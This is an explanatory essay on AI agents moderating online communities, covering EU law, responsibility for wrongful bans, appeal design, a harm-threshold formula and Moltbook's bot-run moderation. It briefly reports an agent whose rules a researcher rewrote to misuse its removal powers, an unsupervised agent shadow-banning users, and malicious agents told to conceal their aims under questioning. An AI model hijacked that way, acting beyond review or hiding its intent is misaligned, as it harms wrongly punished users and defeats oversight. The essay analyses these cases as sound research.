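Default decisions are common in disputes over suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average. It can't force a platform to comply, so a default decision in the user's favour may change nothing. The Hansons live in the EU and could have used a body like this, but they might have won their case without getting their accounts back.

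### What the Digital Services Act requires

Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has applied to all the online services it covers. Four of its articles matter most to someone punished by an automated system.

| Article | What the service must do | Are small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation tools in its terms, including algorithmic decision-making and human review | No |
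| 15 | Report on its moderation at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Yes |
| 17 | Give the user a statement of reasons for a removal, suspension or similar restriction | No |
| 20 | Offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision | Yes |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. It loses the exemptions if the EU designates its service as a very large platform.

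Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the statement of reasons must give the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated means in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. A plausible reason that a model generates afterwards doesn't seem to meet this standard, because it may leave out the facts the decision was based on. The service doesn't have to send a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so most spammers wouldn't receive one.

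Article 20 lets software make the first decision, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the service can't make solely by automated means. A reviewer who approves the software's answer after a glance might satisfy the wording without giving the user any real protection.

The European Commission has enforced some of these duties against Meta. In October 2025, it found in a preliminary assessment that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. Meta promised to change this, and the Commission later made those promises binding, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. Meta has four months to let users describe their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

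Canada has taken a softer approach. After 60 complaints about lost accounts, Meta signed a letter promising "reasonable efforts" to help people recover them, as CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports. Under the letter, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), Meta has 30 days to correct any breach before the commissioner can continue his investigation.

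### How far the law reaches volunteers

The Digital Services Act defines content moderation as something that providers of online services do. The camera server's six moderators only use Discord's service, and they enforce their own rules, not Discord's terms. On the most natural reading of the Act, then, neither they nor their agent owe a muted member a statement of reasons. Discord does owe the member one if it bans their account itself.

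The boundary is less clear for tools such as Reddit's Rules Hub, where moderators choose the rule but the company's model applies it. A member could argue that Reddit is moderating and therefore owes an explanation.

Volunteers who run forum software on their own server look more like a provider. They would almost certainly count as small, so they wouldn't need a complaint system or an annual report, but Articles 14 and 17 might still apply. A free hobby forum could fall outside the Act, which covers services that people normally provide for payment. In most volunteer communities, a fair appeal therefore depends on what the moderators choose to offer.

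### Who answers for a wrong ban

Several people and companies contribute to an agent's decision, and each can blame another. The operator may say that the team voted for the agent, the owner may say that somebody else wrote the prompt, and the model provider may say that it didn't know the server existed. Asking what each of them controlled helps to establish who is responsible.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
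|---|---|---|
| Operator | The prompt, tools, limits and updates | Permissions nobody agreed to, and skipped tests |
| Community owner and moderators | Whether to use an agent, the rules and the reviews | Vague rules, unread approvals and the lack of an appeal |
| Platform | How it carries out requests, and its own filters | Penalties that differ from what anyone requested |
| Model provider | The model and changes to it | Known defects it hid, and changes it didn't announce |

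If the operator gave the agent a ban permission that the team had refused, the operator is mostly to blame. If the platform turns a temporary restriction into a ban, as Discord's software did in 2026, the platform should be held responsible. If a new model version starts misreading jokes, the provider is partly responsible, but so is an operator who didn't rerun the saved cases after the update.

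A banned member can't see any of this and shouldn't have to investigate it. The community should restore the member first and work out afterwards who was at fault. Whether anyone also owes compensation depends on national law and on contracts. For most bans from a hobby server, the loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit, but a business can lose more. One New Zealand photographer told FutureFive that Meta had charged him more than $1,300 for adverts he couldn't pause while locked out.

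### The argument that the bot did it

After a wrong ban, a moderator might say that nobody is to blame because "the bot did it". As a full argument, this has five steps:

1. The agent chose to ban the member, and no person did.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that ban.
3. People are to blame only for harm they chose or could have foreseen.
4. An agent can't be to blame for anything.
5. If nobody is to blame, nobody owes the member a remedy.

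The first premise is false if a moderator approved the ban. If nobody approved it, the premise is true but leaves out the person who gave the agent permission to ban people.

A team usually can't foresee which members will be wrongly banned, but it can foresee that some will be. If 1% of an agent's bans are wrong, a team that lets it issue 300 should expect about three mistakes. A team that accepts that risk on its members' behalf has to justify it. It could do so if it had tested the agent, limited its powers and checked its work, but it would have a much weaker case if it had installed the agent and left it unsupervised.

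We can therefore accept the third premise and still blame the team, which could foresee that somebody would be harmed in this way. The fourth premise is plausible for current agents. For example, Ash, the agent that apologised repeatedly for naming researchers without their consent, had nothing to lose and couldn't repair the harm. If an agent can't answer for its actions, that is a reason to make sure a person is responsible for them.

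The last step is the weakest. A careful team may be blameless for a rare error and still owe the member a remedy, because it has the power to lift the ban. Similarly, someone who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake may not deserve blame, but still has to give it back.

### A minimum appeal procedure for the camera server

The Oversight Board upheld a ban on an account that had threatened a journalist, and its decision includes principles for account bans that a small team can adapt. Though these aren't formal recommendations, the Board says that people should be told which rule they broke and what part automation played, be able to appeal in writing, and keep access to the reasons after losing the account.

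| Part | What the camera server promises |
|---|---|
| Notice | A private message when the penalty starts, with its length, the agent's part in it and an email address for appeals |
| Reason | The rule's wording, the member's message and any memory note the agent had read, copied by software from the log |
| A named human | One moderator, on a weekly rota, who had no part in the penalty and can reverse it alone |
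| Deadline | A decision within 24 hours for a held message and 72 hours for a ban |
| Restoration | Full reversal of the penalty, followed by a check that it worked |

Banned members need the email address because they can't write in the server. The software should send a ban notice before the member loses access, since the bot may not be able to message them afterwards. If the appeal names this week's moderator, another moderator should handle it. Whoever decides the appeal should read the messages and the member's statement before any reason the agent wrote.

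If the deadline passes without a decision, the penalty should end. This gives the team a reason to answer, and the moderators can end the penalty themselves, whereas Appeals Centre Europe cannot carry out its own default decisions. But forty raiders could all appeal and return after three days. The team should therefore treat a raid as one case and let penalties lapse automatically only for people who had been members for at least 30 days.

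A ten-minute timeout ends long before anyone can review it, but an appeal is still worthwhile because the record may count against the member next time. The agent proposes about 35 timeouts a week. If one in ten leads to an appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, the moderator on duty will spend a little over half an hour a week on them.

To put things right for the newcomer with the Leica, the moderators would need to end his timeout, clear his record, and undo the other effects of the false note about the courier.

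## How much to grant: speed and workload against error and misuse

If the camera server's agent had only been able to flag messages, the newcomer with the Leica would have had nothing to appeal. But a real scam posted at 3:30 a.m. would have stayed up until a moderator woke at seven. How much power an agent should have depends on how those two harms compare, which varies with the action and the case.

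### The case for wide permissions

Moderation is more work than volunteers can easily do. Reddit's moderators made about 25 million removals by hand in the second half of 2025. At 30 seconds each, those would have taken more than 1,100 hours of unpaid work a day. When Abonizio and colleagues asked moderators to imagine future uses of AI, some were too burned out to think beyond the daily demands of the job. Communities can also grow faster than teams can recruit and train volunteers. One moderator in the study said their subreddit had grown from 15 million to 20 million members in about a month, and that people were commenting without having read the rules.

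Waiting for a human moderator can also harm members. Suppose 60 members an hour see a fake courier offer and one in a hundred of them pays. If the offer stays up from four until seven in the morning, about two people lose money. An agent that hides it within ten seconds would almost certainly prevent any losses.

Reddit makes a similar argument for its own site-wide enforcement. In July 2026, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the company said it had cut the time between detection and enforcement to less than five seconds. It said this had reduced users' exposure to harmful content by more than 40%. The five-second figure excludes any time before Reddit's systems detect a post. Engadget doesn't report how many of these decisions were wrong.

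Human moderators are imperfect too. Abonizio and colleagues found cases where two moderators with the same evidence reached different conclusions depending on their standing in the community. Some moderators also use their powers to settle personal grudges. An agent has no friends in the community to favor, and a proper audit log records everything it does. If it bans the wrong person less often than tired volunteers do, leaving every ban to a person means accepting more wrongful bans.

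One moderator in the study went further, saying an "overzealous" AI "would be fine during a hurricane". Their community was in an area prone to natural disasters, where a blackout could cut off the whole team.

### The case against wide permissions

An agent makes far more decisions than a person, so the same error rate does more damage. A volunteer who decides 50 cases a day and is wrong 2% of the time makes one mistake a day, while an agent with the same error rate that decides 10,000 cases a day makes 200.

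Wide permissions also give hostile members more to gain from taking control of an agent. Ash, the agent whose "constitution" a researcher rewrote, was able to remove people from a server because it had permission to do so. An attacker can waste the moderators' time with an agent that can only flag messages, but can run the server overnight with one that has full powers.

Local judgement is hard to replace. In one subreddit that Abonizio and colleagues studied, a long-time member wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator didn't think the member meant violence, but remembered that the phrase had started fights before and removed the comment without warning the member. An agent could read the thread and the member's history, but it wouldn't know about those earlier fights unless it had access to a record of them. All 13 communities in the study also relaxed their written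 rules at certain times or in certain places, so an agent that enforced the rules consistently would keep making the same mistakes in those cases.

The study distinguishes "shielding", or protecting a community from harm, from "shepherding", or coaching people who mean well. When two regulars on a small Discord server began to quarrel, a moderator muted both for a while, then wrote to each privately to find out what had happened and suggest how to behave better. An agent can easily do the muting, but many moderators considered the coaching the most meaningful part of their work and didn't want to automate it. That is a good reason to let an agent take over spam, which would give volunteers more time for coaching, and to leave quarrels to people.

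Moderators may also lose skills they still need. According to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*, some spam accounts have convincing posting histories and carefully timed mentions of a brand, and moderators say they increasingly rely on recognising patterns, rather than on automated systems, to catch them. People who stop reading posts will get worse at recognising these patterns, and new moderators may never learn how.

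Reddit has introduced a training queue in which newer moderators practise on real examples from their own subreddit, and experienced ones can add explanations (PiunikaWeb, 2026). A team with an agent could use the agent's cases in the same way, hiding its decision until the trainee has decided. The team would also find out how often its members disagree with the agent.

Jigsaw, which built its prototype from this research, decided to give the tool to professional safety teams instead of volunteer moderators, partly because early tests raised concerns about misuse.

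### When acting at once pays

The two cases can be compared with a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. D is the harm the agent prevents by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and E is the harm it does by acting against an acceptable post, up to the moment someone reverses the action. On average, acting now prevents pD of harm and causes (1 − p)E. It pays when the first is larger:

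pD > (1 − p)E

pD + pE > E

**p > E / (D + E)**

Suppose that wrongly hiding a post for ten minutes does one unit of harm, a wrongful ban does 50, and acting at once against a real scam prevents four. The agent should then hide the post if p is above 1/5, but ban the author only if p is above 50/54, or about 0.93. In the earlier example of a large community, 65% of the agent's removals were correct, which is well above the threshold for hiding posts but far below the one for banning people.

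A team can only guess at D and E, but the threshold for bans doesn't depend much on the exact guess. It is 0.88 if a wrongful ban does 30 units of harm and 0.96 if it does 100.

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing, which makes bans look better than they are. Suppose that hiding the post prevents four units of harm and banning the author prevents six, because a banned scammer can't keep collecting names from the member list. Compared with hiding the post, the ban adds two units of benefit and 49 units of possible harm, so the agent should prefer it only if p is above 49/51, or about 0.96. If the ban prevents no more harm than hiding the post, hiding is better unless the agent is certain.

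The formula also weakens the argument that an agent needs more power when no moderator is awake. A scam then stays up longer, which increases D, but a wrongful ban also lasts longer, which increases E. If both double, the threshold stays the same.

A hurricane would justify giving an agent wider powers only if D grew faster than E. This could happen with false evacuation advice, which can kill someone within hours. But an agent that hides too many posts might also hide a genuine request for help, and then E would be very large. Even in an emergency, the powers an agent should have depend on the kind of post.

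### Why p is hard to know

The formula needs a probability, but a model's confidence may not be a reliable estimate of it. A model is **calibrated** if about 90% of the posts it rates as 90% likely to break a rule do break one. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to guess the purpose of posts by AI agents, and had to correct its confidence heavily.

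Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they add up to one. A T of 1 changes nothing, and the best value for this model was 7.86. With only two possible answers, this correction turns 99% confidence into about 64%. To reach the ban threshold of 0.93 after the correction, the model would need initial odds of about 400 million to one.

Stronger models may need much less correction. But a team that put the uncorrected 99% into the formula would ban people on evidence only somewhat better than a coin toss. Estimating p from the agent's checked decisions is safer, with a separate estimate for each kind of case, such as links from new accounts or insults between regulars.

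Even a well-measured p is useless against a hostile member who finds a trick that fools the agent every time, such as quoting a rival out of context. The p calculated from the agent's record may still be 0.95, which is high enough for a ban. A limit on E would help, because using the trick twenty times does 20 units of harm if the agent can only hide posts for ten minutes, and 1,000 if it can ban people.

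A third difficulty is that many communities may use the same model. Suppose a woman belongs to ten camera communities, each with a 1% chance of wrongly banning her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of all ten banning her is practically zero. If they all use one model with similar prompts, and it misreads her sense of humour, the chance could be close to 1%. Each ban would also do more harm because she would have nowhere else to go. If that raised E from 50 to 150, the threshold would rise from 0.93 to 0.97.

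A scammer who finds a wording that gets past the model can also use it in all ten communities. Shared mistakes are sometimes easier to notice, as when Discord banned people for pictures of grids. But each small team would see only one or two odd bans, and would have to compare them with the other teams' bans to find the pattern.

### Four grants on two nights

Suppose the camera server's moderators sleep until seven. At four one morning, 43 accounts join within ten minutes. Forty belong to raiders who start posting scam links, and the other three belong to people who have just watched a video about repairing shutters. On another night, two members who have known each other for six years trade insults for an hour over a ruined lens.

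| Grant | Raid | Argument between regulars |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | The links stay up for three hours, but nobody loses access by mistake | The argument continues until the two get tired, and a moderator reads it at seven |
| Short, reversible holds | The links disappear within seconds, and some newcomers' posts may wait until seven | The agent may mute one or both for ten minutes, perhaps over a joke |
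| Full powers with later review | The agent bans the raiders within a minute, and may ban the newcomers until at least seven | One of them may wake up to a ban and an apology |
| Full powers without review | The raiders are out, but a newcomer banned by mistake may never get back in | A member of six years stays out until friends ask what happened |

Flagging alone is too little for the raid. If the agent judged the new accounts only by when they joined, p would be 40/43, or 0.93. That is just enough to prefer a ban to doing nothing, but less than the 0.96 needed to prefer a ban to a hold. For an account that posts the same link as thirty others, p is probably above 0.99, and the formula would allow a ban. But the agent would gain little by banning it, because the cap of twelve timeouts an hour doesn't apply to holds. The agent can keep every link out of sight until the moderators ban all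 forty accounts at seven.

Reviewing bans matters more than issuing them quickly. If the agent wrongly bans the three newcomers, moderators who check at seven can let them back in after three hours. If leaving out this check raised the harm of a wrongful ban from 50 units to 500, the threshold would rise to 0.99. Giving the agent full powers without review would save only the few minutes it takes to go through the raid as one case.

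The agent should only flag the argument between old friends. Language models performed at or near chance on cases where human moderators disagreed, so p may be around 0.5. This is well above the 0.2 needed for a short hold, but that threshold was calculated for a scam. No money is at stake in the argument, so acting at once might prevent only half a unit of harm. Muting one friend gives the other the last word, which might do two units of harm if it is unfair. The threshold is then 2/2.5, or 0.8, which is higher than p. If one of them threatens the other, D rises and a hold becomes reasonable.

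So no single grant is best for both nights. Reddit's Rules Hub already offers a simple mixed grant, since moderators choose the consequence for each rule separately. The camera server would also need the grant to depend on who is posting. Its agent could hold links from accounts less than a day old but only flag insults between established members. The checking layer could apply these conditions, so the agent wouldn't have to decide which powers it had.

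### Moltbook: an agent in charge

The best-known agent with nearly unlimited moderation powers is Clawd Clawderberg of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026. According to Platformer, Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, installed OpenClaw on a new computer, named the agent and explained his idea to it. Fortune (2026) reports that he watched the agent build the site from scratch.

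Schlicht told NBC News that the agent also moderated the site by itself. In an interview quoted in Mint's *What is Moltbook?*, he said it was making announcements, deleting spam and "shadow banning" people who abused the system, which means hiding their posts from others without telling them. Schlicht also said he had "no idea" what the agent was doing.

The evidence for this comes mainly from Schlicht himself. In a post on X reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Moltbook* (2026), he called Clawderberg the bot "that runs" the site, but Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild* says the bot only partly ran and moderated it. None of these articles includes a log of the bot's decisions, so it's unclear how much of the moderation the bot did.

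If Schlicht's description is accurate, the moderating agent had close to full powers without review. Someone under a shadow ban doesn't know there is anything to appeal. But the harm from a mistake was probably small, because the accounts were supposed to belong to programs. The owner of a wrongly hidden agent might lose some attention, but wouldn't be cut off from friends. Moltbook is therefore a better test of whether an agent can control spam than of what happens to people it punishes by mistake.

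### Spam, and what removed it

Spam was a problem on Moltbook almost immediately. thezvi's *Welcome to Moltbook* listed the site's top posts on its first Saturday, and four of the first eight promoted cryptocurrencies. Platformer also found coordinated manipulation by crypto promoters and no reliable way to tell whether a bot or a person had written a post.

A much larger wave followed from 7 to 9 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) counted 79,227 posts in those three days and found that the platform later removed 69.3% of them. It removed 89% of the 57,113 posts from 9 February, compared with 1.1% of the posts from the site's first phase. Only about 1% of the posts left after the cleanup were spam.

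The paper calls this moderation "massive and effective", and it did clean up the site. But the posts were up long enough for the researchers to collect them, so other agents could have read them too. The figures also don't show whether Clawderberg or a person removed the posts.

They also don't show how many removals were mistakes. The researchers compared the 57,093 deleted posts with a list of spam keywords, and about 7,500 didn't match. Many of these were probably spam that used different words, but some may have been harmless. Someone would have to read a sample to find out, and an owner who doesn't know what the site's moderator is doing is unlikely to have arranged that.

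*Form Without Function* (2026) describes the site's moderation mechanisms more bleakly, as "functionally inactive". Agents hardly ever voted a post down, and high scores from other agents had little to do with a post's quality. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced any community norms.

The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. The platform centrally deleted spam in bulk, while ordinary members did almost none of the work that, on Reddit, brings bad posts to a moderator's attention. Without useful votes or reports, a central moderator has to find every bad post itself and has little outside information to help it catch its mistakes. The platform would also have had many kinds of abuse to look for, since *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity on the site.

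A daily posting limit would have stopped some of the flood of posts without anyone having to judge their content. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted about 2.2 million posts over 60 days. The busiest 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of them, and one agent wrote 10,235, or about one every eight minutes. A limit of 20 posts a day would have kept that agent to 1,200.

The site's most serious failure was in security rather than moderation. Platformer reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a badly configured database that exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. A thief with one of those tokens could probably have posted as somebody else's agent, and even a moderator that judged the posts perfectly would then have banned the wrong account.

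Moltbook later tried to deal with the identity problem by introducing a reverse CAPTCHA in February, according to Wikipedia's *Moltbook*. The test is meant to let programs in and keep people out. It does little against spam, because spammers can run agents too. Meta has since taken over the site.

### Questioning a suspected agent

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested questioning agents about their posts as another way to moderate a site like Moltbook. They had language models write posts and comments for Moltbook's communities, and gave each model hidden instructions. Some models were told to take part honestly, and others to advertise covertly, push a political agenda, extract information or post spam. The study didn't examine the site's actual moderation.

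The moderating model, again Qwen3 8B, first read the post and gave each of these five intentions a probability. It then asked the agent up to three questions. One was about how the agent had come to write the post, and another requested checkable details. In the third, the moderator made a confident claim about the agent's aim and let the agent correct it.

The moderator didn't judge whether an answer sounded honest. It calculated how likely an agent with each intention would be to give that answer, and updated the probabilities:

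**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (fit − usual fit))**

Here "fit" is the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The researchers set β at 15.4. If an answer's fit with covert advertising is 0.1 higher than usual, the weight of that intention is multiplied by about 4.7 before rescaling. The questions stop early once the moderator is 98% sure whether the agent is honest.

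In communities like those used to adjust the system, it caught 67% of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the honest ones. In six unfamiliar communities, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 7.0%. When the researchers told malicious agents to act harmless under questioning, the system caught slightly more of them in the familiar communities, 71%. The detection rate of a language model that simply read and judged the same answers fell from 64% to 53%. Attackers who had studied the method might still evade the system better than agents given this one instruction.

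The system flags an agent when the probability that it is malicious reaches 50%. By the threshold formula, 50% is right only if a false flag and a missed attack do equal harm. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider a false flag more harmful. If it is twice as harmful, the threshold should be 67%.

The base rate is a bigger problem, because more than 40% of the test cases were malicious. In a community where only 2% were, the same error rates would make just 13% of the system's flags correct, below the 20% needed even to hide a post for ten minutes. The system could still flag cases for a person, but it would need about 18 calls to the model for each post. During Moltbook's spam wave, when more than two thirds of posts were bad, about 94% of its flags would have been correct if it detected spam as reliably as other malicious posts. But the keyword list that researchers drew up afterwards matched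 87% of the posts the platform deleted, without any calls to a model.
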